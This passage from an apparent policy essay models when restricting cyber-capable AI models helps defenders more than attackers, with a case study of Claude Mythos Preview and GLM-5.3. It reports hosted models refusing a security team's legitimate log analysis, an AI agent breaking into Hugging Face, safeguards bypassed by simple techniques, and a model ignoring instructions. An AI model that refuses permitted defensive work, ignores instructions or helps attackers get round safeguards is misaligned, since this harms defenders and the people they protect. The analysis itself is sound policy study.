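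Discounting at rate ρ has the same effect as supposing that the capability will become worthless at a random moment, with rate ρ. When two independent events have rates a and b, the chance that the first happens before the second is a/(a + b). So the fraction λ/(λ + ρ) is the chance that the group finds its substitute while the capability is still worth having. For adversaries it is 0.95/1.30, or 73%, and for defenders 0.70/1.05, or 67%. The fraction rises with λ, so it is always larger for the group that finds a substitute faster.

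The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, already uses this argument against restricted tiers. It objects that tiers do not stop attackers from getting capable models, but do stop unselected defenders. Commey's result supports this objection only if unselected defenders take longer than attackers to find a substitute, so evidence that attackers have one is not enough. If both groups wait for the same open-weight model and can run it on the same day, they find a substitute at the same rate and restriction favours neither.

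The same rates determine who gains most from immediate release. A group that would probably have found a substitute gains little. After t years, release has raised a group's expected capability by e^(−λt) times the model's usefulness to the group. If the model is equally useful to both groups, the gain after one year is 0.39 of that usefulness for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders.

Other rates can reverse this. With λ_S = 0.2 and λ_D = 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders, because defenders would soon have had a substitute anyway. If the model is much more useful for attack, adversaries can gain more even when they find substitutes faster. In Commey's example, λ_S = 2, λ_D = 0.5 and the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. Adversaries then gain 0.68 and defenders gain 0.61.

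### Why this does not justify release

Comparing adversaries with defenders leaves out opportunistic misusers. They have almost no substitutes while the weights are restricted, so release gives them nearly the full capability, a gain of about 1 on the same scale. Suppose that one unit of capability does as much good in a defender's hands as it does harm in anyone else's. Release then adds 0.50 units of protection after a year and 1.39 units of harm. Even before counting any irreversible loss, the protection outweighs the harm only if opportunistic misusers do at most about a ninth as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries.

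Faster adversaries strengthen the case for release. Commey shows this in a simplified version in which harm is proportional to capability. M is the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. Immediate release allows all of M, while restriction prevents some of it, but prevents less if adversaries find a substitute sooner. If restriction would beat release by 60% of M when adversaries never find a substitute, it loses that lead once λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) reaches 60%. This happens at λ_S = 0.525, an average wait of 23 months for a substitute. If restriction's lead without a substitute were larger than M, for instance because of severe opportunistic misuse, restriction would remain better however fast the adversaries were.

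The extreme case is a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Restriction can't take that capability away, and it may deprive domestic defenders of a useful tool. Even then, with a discount rate of 0.35 and a one-time loss of 0.38, release is worthwhile only if the yearly gain to defenders and other users, minus the extra misuse, exceeds 0.35 × 0.38, or about 0.13.

### The chance of a useful head start

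Under a defender-first window, the public receives the model at time τ. The selected defenders need working protection before then and before adversaries find a substitute. Commey models the deployment of that protection with a rate μ, so it takes 1/μ years on average.

The probability takes three steps:

1. The chance that deployment finishes in a very short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt.
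2. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at time t is e^(−λ_S t). Because the two times are independent, the chance of both is μe^(−(μ+λ_S)t) dt.
3. Adding up these chances from 0 to τ, which means integrating, gives the result:

chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ))

The first factor is the chance that deployment happens before substitution. The second is the chance that either one happens before the public release.

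With μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95 and a window of half a year, the sum of the rates is 3.45. The first factor is 2.5/3.45 = 0.725 and the second is 1 − e^(−1.725) = 0.822, so the chance is about 60%. In 23% of cases the adversaries finish first, and in 18% the public release comes before either side finishes.

A window can also be nearly useless. With μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4 and a one-year window, the chance is 0.111 × 0.989, or about 11%. Defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, so even an unlimited window would give defenders only a one-in-nine chance.

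Helping defenders work faster can achieve more than giving them more time. In the first example, doubling the window to a year raises the chance from 60% to 70%, while doubling the deployment rate raises it to 80%. Funding testers and maintainers may therefore help more than extra months of secrecy.

In the formula, the substitute's arrival time is unpredictable. Suppose instead that an open-weight equivalent will arrive after exactly six months, that adversaries have no other source, and that the developer does not publish sooner. The defenders then have to finish within six months, and their chance of doing so is 1 − e^(−0.5μ), which is about 71% for μ = 2.5 and 22% for μ = 0.5. Announcing a twelve-month window would not improve either figure.

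A predictable date helps the defenders. If the substitute arrived at a random time that averaged six months, and the developer never published, the chance for μ = 2.5 would be 2.5/4.5, or 56%, instead of 71%. Very early arrivals lower the chance more than late ones raise it.

The result also depends on the length of the lag. For μ = 2.5, the lag of four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute measured for hacking in July 2026 would give defenders a 57% to 77% chance of deploying in time. For a 90% chance within six months, they would need an average deployment time of about 2.6 months.

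These figures are for one typical deployment. If defenders have 1,000 flaws to repair and a 71% chance of repairing each in time, about 290 will still be unrepaired when the substitute arrives, and an attacker may need only one of them.

### A rival calculation

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, also model a race between defenders and attackers, but divide it into stages. A defender must find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, then wait while users install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. In each week-long round, each side has some chance of completing its next stage.

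To estimate those chances, Landolt and colleagues used five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to interpret benchmark results. By their estimates, a defender with Claude Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks on average to release a fix for one flaw. An attacker with the same model needs about seven weeks to build an exploit, but one with only the older Opus 4.6 needs nearly twelve. Early access can therefore let defenders finish before attackers, who would finish first if both sides had the newer model.

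Landolt and colleagues found that a defender-first window was the best policy in 80% to 95% of random draws from the experts' estimates, depending on which model the developer was releasing. For Mythos Preview, with two flaws to repair, the best window was 24 weeks. That length depends on the cost they assumed for delay, and they don't present it as a precise recommendation.

Landolt and colleagues' attackers also have no outside substitute and keep the older model until the developer publishes the new one, which removes the risk that Commey wanted to study. With a 168-day window and μ = 2.5, Commey's formula gives a 68% chance of a head start when λ_S is zero and 58% when it is 0.95. Landolt and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence for giving defenders a head start when the developer holds the only copy, but weaker evidence once open-weight models are close behind.

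### The simulation

Commey also compared all four policies in a fuller version of the model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. With the values from his main example, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranked best, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access ranked well below both, and minimally restricted release ranked last. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because he had capped the window at two years and the best length fell close to that cap.

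He then varied thirteen inputs at once, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. He tested 2,048 combinations, spread across a range he chose for each input, then repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges. The table shows how often each policy came out best.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
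| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrower ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the combinations and minimally restricted release won 0.5%. Controlled access won about four times as often with the widest ranges as with the narrowest, though the equations were the same. The shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. The 43.6% mostly reflects Commey's choice of ranges, so it is weak support for publishing weights.

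The patterns within the simulation are more informative than the totals. Over the ranges tested, the number of casual attackers a release would create mattered more than how quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes. The share won by controlled access rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest, but fell only from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of adversary substitution rates to 12.9% in the fastest. It also fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as Commey increased the benefits of openness.

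The defender-first window won 642 combinations, but 118 of those wins were by less than 0.01, compared with a typical margin of 0.23 across all combinations. In a near tie, a developer could reasonably choose whichever policy is easier to correct later.

The right inputs also differ between biology and hacking. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that biology probably favours attackers more than hacking does, but that refusals can reduce biological risk while hindering defenders less than they do in hacking. In Commey's equations, both differences would strengthen the case for keeping a model with dangerous biological skills on a hosted service, where its refusals stay in place. A finding that publication is best for a model with hacking skills would therefore not carry over to one with dangerous biological skills.

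### What nobody has measured

Commey's inputs are illustrative, and he did not estimate them from data. He lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long it takes to turn access into tested, working protection;
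- how many people would attack only because of a public release, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra protection wider participation produces, and how cheaply each side turns capability into attack or defence;
- how often hosted services block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay on the defender's own systems.

A measured catch-up lag does not supply any of these. It shows when an open-weight model was released, but the equations depend on the day a particular group can start using a substitute.

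The evidence on deployment speed is mixed. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of 63 days to repair a flaw, which would make μ about 5.8 and the chance of finishing within six months about 94%. But by 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them in open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its early-access programme for Mythos Preview. A patch took two weeks on average, but that figure presumably covers only the flaws that had been patched.

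Commey keeps μ constant, but a large batch of flaws also slows the work. At 40 repairs a week, maintainers will fix 87% of 1,200 flaws in six months, but only 26% of 4,000. A model that is better at finding flaws can therefore lower each defender's chance of finishing in time, unless it also speeds up repairs.

There is one well-documented case of blocked defensive work. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The team first tried hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The case shows that a defender with access to a hosted model may still be unable to use it for defensive work, but a single incident can't establish how often this happens.

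### Relaxing the assumptions

The assumption of independent arrival times is least realistic when the substitute is a public download, because adversaries and defenders can then get it on the same day. Adding a shared open release at a rate of 1 a year to both groups in the main example cuts the adversaries' advantage under restriction from 6 percentage points to about 2. This weakens the argument that models should be released immediately because restriction favours adversaries.

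However, a shared release date does not ensure that everyone can use the weights equally soon. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI processors, which a state agency can obtain more easily than a small hospital can. Commey added delays between publication and effective use to the main example. With those delays, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders used the weights effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

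Defenders' progress can also speed up attackers. Once a software maker releases a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack users who haven't installed the update. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker searching the same software, and shows that the attacker moves faster when it expects the bank to repair the flaws it finds. Both effects make a head start less likely than the formula implies. Gans still finds that withholding, staged access or immediate release can each be best, depending on the value of wider access and the bank's legal liability.

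Attackers may find the same flaws before anyone repairs them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, links the change to the growing chance that others will use AI to rediscover a flaw. An attacker who does so has in effect found a substitute, though only for that task. Rediscovery therefore raises λ_S and favours faster repair over a longer window.

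**Treating access as all-or-nothing** can bias a decision towards either release or restriction. Suppose that adversaries get a model with 60% of the restricted capability after three months and a full equivalent after twelve. If harm is proportional to capability, restriction holds back all of the harm for three months and 40% of it for another nine, which is equivalent to 6.6 months of complete delay. An assessor who considers the first model an adequate substitute will estimate a delay of only three months, which favours release. One who counts only the full equivalent will estimate twelve months, which favours restriction.

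Commey's formula also counts no benefit from a deployment that is half finished when the window closes, though a company that has repaired its most exposed systems is safer than one that has repaired none. His simulation ignores any substitutes that unselected defenders find during the window. Correcting either simplification would make the defender-first window look better.

Assuming no leaks from selected defenders makes the delay look better than it should. In April 2026, a few users in a private online forum reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026) added that the group had reportedly not used it for cybersecurity.

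Leaks are another route to a substitute, so their rate adds to λ_S. If each selected organisation has a 2% chance per year of leaking access to a serious adversary, 50 organisations produce about one leak a year, which lowers the chance of a head start in the six-month example from 60% to 50%. With 200 organisations, the chance falls to 33%. Admitting more defenders protects more systems but lowers each defender's chance of finishing first. A leak does less damage if the developer hosts the model, because the developer can shut out an intruder it detects.

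## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: a restriction overtaken within months

Anthropic's restriction on Claude Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a lead of a little under five months over anyone relying on open-weight models. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited access to those defenders. Around the end of August, the Chinese developer Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at turning software flaws into working attacks.

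### Project Glasswing

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed these results to its skill at coding and reasoning.

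Anthropic expected other developers, including some who might take less care, to reach the same level before long. Through Project Glasswing, it tried to let defenders fix flaws first. At launch, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

Partners used the model as a hosted service, and Anthropic kept the weights. The company set no date for wider access. It said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would test them on a less capable model. Some developers attach similar conditions to the release of weights, but this one applied only to public use of a hosted service.

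In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class in 6 to 12 months, so December 2026 at the earliest. GLM-5.3's weights came out about three months after the forecast. The forecast may still prove right, because it was about many companies and GLM-5.3 came from one, but even defenders who had planned for the shortest interval had about three months instead of six.

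### Public access before an open equivalent

On 2 June, Anthropic also wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Within ten days, the public was using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5, which Baptista and Chen describe as Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, went only to vetted organisations.

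No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by then. The strongest open model at hacking that June, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, did no better than Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic had reported in April that Mythos Preview was substantially better than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Anthropic therefore widened public access because it considered its safeguards ready, as it had said it would, not because the restriction had lost its purpose.

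Competitors may have affected the timing. Anthropic wrote in June that cheap models with strong hacking skills were "around the corner", which is a reason to hurry. But the safeguards determined what the public received. Anthropic says its public models block most cybersecurity work, so ordinary users gained a more capable model for other purposes, while its hacking ability was limited to approved users.

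On 12 June the US Commerce Department interrupted the new arrangement by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 48 hours, citing a narrow security concern, according to Yellow's *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 Just Beat GPT-5.5*. Both models went offline worldwide, including for American customers. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day. It ranked second, behind Fable 5, on a web development leaderboard reported in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Programmers who had lost Fable 5 could therefore download a good replacement for some of their work, but security teams had no such replacement for Mythos 5.

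The shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic released a newer public version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Still, it showed a risk of relying on a hosted tier, because a government can use the same control that developers use to block criminals to cut off a hospital's security team with two days' notice.

### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Because of this ability, Z.AI said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, though selected security partners could use it in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as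 its reason for delaying weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

Z.AI described three protections: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is built into the weights, so the other two work only on Z.AI's own service. Z.AI's planned "trusted access" programme, which would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, would also work only there.

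Two weeks was also very little time for defenders. Patches that followed Anthropic's reports took two weeks on average, so a partner that used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw on the first day might have seen a fix by the time the weights came out, but users would have had no time to install it. The delay allowed time to test the model and perhaps retrain it, but not to fix many of the flaws it could find.

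*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's remaining safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards.

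### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.AI compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which went to approved users in June, while Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had restricted in April.

| Test | Run by | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | Z.AI | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | Z.AI | 105 | Mythos 5: 181 |
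| The same, in six hours | Z.AI | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Successful exploit attempts | Anthropic | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Success rate on a second set of exploits | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |

According to Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks, and the gap grew with extra time. Between the second hour and the sixth, GLM-5.3 finished 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 finished 66 more, which suggests that GLM-5.3 ran out of tasks it could do and wasn't just slower.

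GLM-5.3 did better at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5. However, refusals may have lowered Fable 5's score if Z.AI tested the public version. Together, the two results indicate that Z.AI had nearly closed the gap in finding flaws but not in exploiting them, which was the skill that had set Mythos Preview apart.

The ExploitBench score also depends on how the test is run and scored. *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI's description of the model, says the company allowed up to 300 exchanges between the model and the test environment. For each of the 41 tasks, it combined the model's achievements across three revisions, so a single run could have scored lower. GLM-5.3's 54.4% is far above Kimi K3's 32% in CAISI's July assessment, but some of that difference may come from the test settings.

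Anthropic's first test is the best evidence that an open model had caught up with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's success rate runs from about 20% lower than GLM-5.3's to 60% higher. The two models could therefore be equal, or Mythos Preview could have a sizeable lead. On the second set, Mythos Preview's success rate was 50% higher than GLM-5.3's.

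Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting a freely available rival as dangerous, but also in making its own model look stronger. Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open models. On 17 September CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

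The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on complete attacks, which matter more to a victim than isolated exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. It still trailed the leading closed models. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which could make it less useful to both attackers and defenders.

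So the best open models had roughly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, but not Mythos 5, which it was restricting by August. A developer deciding that September whether to publish Mythos Preview's weights could have argued that they would add little to what GLM-5.3 already offered, but the same argument would have failed for Mythos 5.

### What the defenders did with the time

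By the start of June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Far fewer repairs are on record. By 22 May, less than seven weeks into the programme, open-source maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic itself had reported to them. Large companies with paid security staff may have repaired their own products faster.

Flaws were still being found faster than they were fixed. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) reports that by October the partners had 129,000 verified findings and Anthropic's own scanning had added 5,500. The blog post rightly cautions that verifying a flaw does not fix it. When Anthropic launched a wider effort called the Cyber Mission on 8 October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

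The programme's budget may have contributed to this. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. Partners could spend the credits on writing patches as well as finding flaws, and many did. But someone still has to check each patch, and in open-source projects this is often a volunteer. Anthropic recognised in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

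Organisations admitted earlier also had a longer head start. Some launch partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, which gave them about six months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. Those added in June had less than three months. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, and the roughly 200 with access by June were at most about 0.2% of that number. They protected a far larger share of users, because a repair to Windows or Linux reaches everyone who installs it. However, Microsoft's participation did not make a hospital's own software and settings safer.

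Even a finished repair can leave users exposed for a while. Open-source developers often publish the corrected code before they ship an updated program, so attackers can learn from a fix that users cannot yet install. Epoch AI examined this interval, known as the patch gap, in October. Its team used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could steal files from the computer of a Firefox user who merely visited it, in a passage quoted by Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

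Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to bring victims to the site, so a working exploit is only one step in an attack. But if attackers can use a free model to turn published fixes into attacks, defenders need a head start long enough for users to receive the updates, and a count of patched flaws overstates how well users are protected. Software makers can reduce this danger by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them, whether or not anyone restricts a model.

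### The disclosures of October

In the second half of October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to call the month "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and share code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars.

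Open models may have contributed to the surge in disclosures, since GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about two months, but the timing fits other explanations equally well. Successful defensive work would also be expected to produce a surge, because a disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, and defenders do much of that work. Glasswing partners had been collecting findings with a closed model since the spring, and many of those findings would become public as fixes arrived or deadlines passed. OpenAI had also given approved users its own hacking model.

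The thefts and break-ins are better evidence of harm, but they don't show which tools the attackers used. Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of hacks, so the Binance incident doesn't show that hackers needed AI. Investigators would need evidence from the attackers' machines or from traces left on the victim's network. When criminals run an open model themselves, no AI company has a record of their requests, so a lack of proven cases is weak evidence that open models were not involved. AI in general probably contributed to the surge, but nobody has established how much of it was due to open-weight models.

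### Would an open Mythos have been survivable?

A few weeks before the disclosures, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. As evidence, he pointed to GLM-5.3, which had reached the supposedly catastrophic level of ability. Its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public sign that much had changed.

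Others had predicted worse. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to learn of previously unknown flaws in nearly all software and called the likely result "chaos". Anthropic had warned that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe".

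A difficulty with Lambert's comparison is that the world had been preparing since April by the time GLM-5.3 was released. The most important software companies had already used a similar model on their own code, and everyone else had been warned. The restriction, which Lambert considered less necessary than its supporters did, may therefore explain part of the calm in September. But the low repair figures weaken this objection. If maintainers had fixed only a small share of the known flaws, attackers in September still had most of the opportunities they would have had in April, yet no catastrophe followed.

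A month is also a short test, because criminals need time to build a new model into their operations and victims may not notice a break-in for months. On 30 October, with the disclosures under way, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had described a period of instability rather than a collapse.

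The two sides are therefore closer than their headlines suggest. Lambert accepts that an open Mythos would have caused additional attacks, and his more careful opponents did not predict that society would stop working. They disagree about the amount of harm and how much open models help defenders. Fasano and colleagues take an intermediate position. They judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but accept that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

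In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe considers open models the more serious danger, even when they are weaker, because no single task holds most cybercriminals back. They have to break in, stay hidden and spread through a network, and a model running on private machines could help with all of these tasks, with people supervising teams of AI agents. On his view, comparing exploit scores misses much of the risk, because a moderately skilled model that nobody monitors may be more useful to a criminal gang than a highly skilled one that refuses their requests or reports them.

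A commentary in Lawfare draws the opposite policy conclusion from a similar premise. It predicts that everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, calls the effort to keep such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle", and recommends that governments concentrate on tightening cybersecurity. That is sound advice for the long run, but a restriction that is certain to fail in five months can still be worthwhile if defenders repair important systems in that time, and Glasswing's partners did repair some.

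I think Lambert is probably right that an open release in April would have been survivable. But survivability is too low a standard for publishing weights, since a release can do a great deal of avoidable damage without bringing down public infrastructure. It would be better to compare the attacks the delay prevented with the defensive work it blocked, but neither side has measured either.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also casts doubt on how much Mythos Preview itself changed. It reports that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without the model, and that the security firm Aisle claimed in June that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. If skilled attackers had comparable methods, the restriction mainly held back less skilled people, who also gain the most from a free model with weak safeguards.

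### The restricted tiers after GLM-5.3

If an open equivalent removes the purpose of a restriction, one might expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have relaxed theirs in the autumn. Anthropic did widen access for approved users. On 6 October, about five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, it divided its programme for vetted security professionals into three tiers, each with access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Claudenews calls the tiers Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access.

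In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic said that defenders need the best tools to secure their systems. It had planned the expansion before GLM-5.3 became public. In April it promised a verification programme for security professionals, and on 2 June it said it intended to expand the programme to give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities. GLM-5.3 may have made the expansion more urgent, especially as Anthropic had published its warning about the model only a week earlier. But arguing that defenders need better tools because attackers have a new one is different from arguing that a restriction no longer prevents harm.

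Anthropic's generally available models kept safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes reduced safeguards as available only to vetted professionals. Approved organisations generally had to let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse. That requirement may discourage security teams with confidential evidence. They can instead run GLM-5.3 on their own machines without sharing any data.

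In June, about two months before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI loosened its approved tier by making GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more permissive and more capable. When OpenAI's Greg Brockman responded to the news about GLM-5.3 in August, he warned about open models and did not propose matching their openness. OpenAI became stricter with its next major model, Astra, and published that model's Critical rating within days of the GLM-5.3 release.

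Both companies thus treated a capable open model as a new danger to defend against. Anthropic's tiers also cover "new models moving forward", so an open model that matches an older model in a tier does not call the whole tier into question. When Kimi K3.1 Pro proved comparable to Mythos 5 in December, Anthropic's approved users had already had Mythos 5.1 for at least about two months.

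## Reviewing a restriction: dates, triggers and tests

When GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided for itself what this meant for its restricted tiers. A review rule would settle part of that decision in advance by setting out who must review a restriction, when, and what they must find before it changes. US export law and the EU's AI rules already contain such provisions, and some refer directly to what people can get elsewhere.

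### Three ways to start a review

| What starts the review | Who must act | Burden of proof | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Whoever imposed the restriction | On nobody, unless the rule assigns it | The date comes too late, or the review becomes a formality |
| A trigger | Whoever watches for the named event, then the reviewer | On the watcher, to show that the event has happened | The event is vague, or nobody is watching |
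| A request | The person who wants the change | Usually on that person | The requester lacks evidence, or the reviewer may decline to look |

Fixed dates are the easiest to enforce, because anyone can check whether a review took place, but they can delay a response to new releases. If an open equivalent is equally likely to appear on any day between two yearly reviews, the next review comes six months later on average. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a review on the first anniversary would have come about seven months late. Monthly reviews would shorten the delay, but people who sign the same form every month tend to stop reading it. Setting a date also doesn't determine what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the rule doesn't cover that case, the restriction continues, and in practice whoever wants it loosened has to make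 the case.

A trigger can work much faster if someone is monitoring for it. In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA recommended that the federal government collect evidence on open-weight models, including the capability gap between open and proprietary models, and compare it with thresholds set in advance. NTIA wanted to know when open weights had become risky enough for the government to change its approach. The same monitoring would show when a restriction on a closed model had lost its purpose.

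A trigger such as "a comparable open model appears" invites argument, because people mean several things by "comparable". A more precise trigger, such as "an open-weight model completes 40% of a named set of simulated attacks with its safeguards removed", leaves much less to dispute. Even a precise trigger can go off by chance. If an institute screens twelve open models a year with a quick test that wrongly reports a match 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A trigger should therefore start a full review and never loosen the restriction by itself, so that a false alarm leads to some weeks of testing and not to a mistaken publication that nobody can undo.

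Requests involve the people whom a restriction hinders, who therefore have a reason to notice when it has stopped working. The researcher who asked why model R was still restricted made such a request. She can test the open model S but has no access to R's weights, so R's developer could reject her request for lacking evidence that only the developer can produce. Under a fairer rule, she would provide reasonable public evidence, and the developer would then have to get both models tested. Even so, large companies with lawyers will make more requests than volunteer maintainers.

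The three methods work better together. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess their safety frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think that something has seriously undermined them. If nobody notices such a problem, the yearly assessment still limits how long it can last.

### The open-model test in the AI Diffusion Rule

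The US government once wrote the open frontier directly into an export control. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to send certain model weights abroad, with an exception for companies based in some allied countries. The control applied to a model's weights only if all of the following were true:

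- The developer had trained the model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.
- Nobody had published the weights.
- The model was at least as powerful as the most powerful open-weight model.

Under the last condition, a closed model would drop out of the control automatically once a stronger open-weight model appeared, without a set date, a request or a hearing. Companies normally classify their own products under US export law, so a developer would have had to decide whether its model was still controlled and face penalties if it decided wrongly.

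The word "powerful" was difficult to apply. BIS chose the 10²⁶ figure because it considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. If officials also used computation to compare closed models with open ones, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer have been controlled once someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶. An open model that reached the same ability with a quarter of the closed model's computation would not have lifted the control, although it would have been an equally good substitute. Comparing the models' abilities would solve this problem, but it would require the kind of testing that BIS had used computation to avoid.

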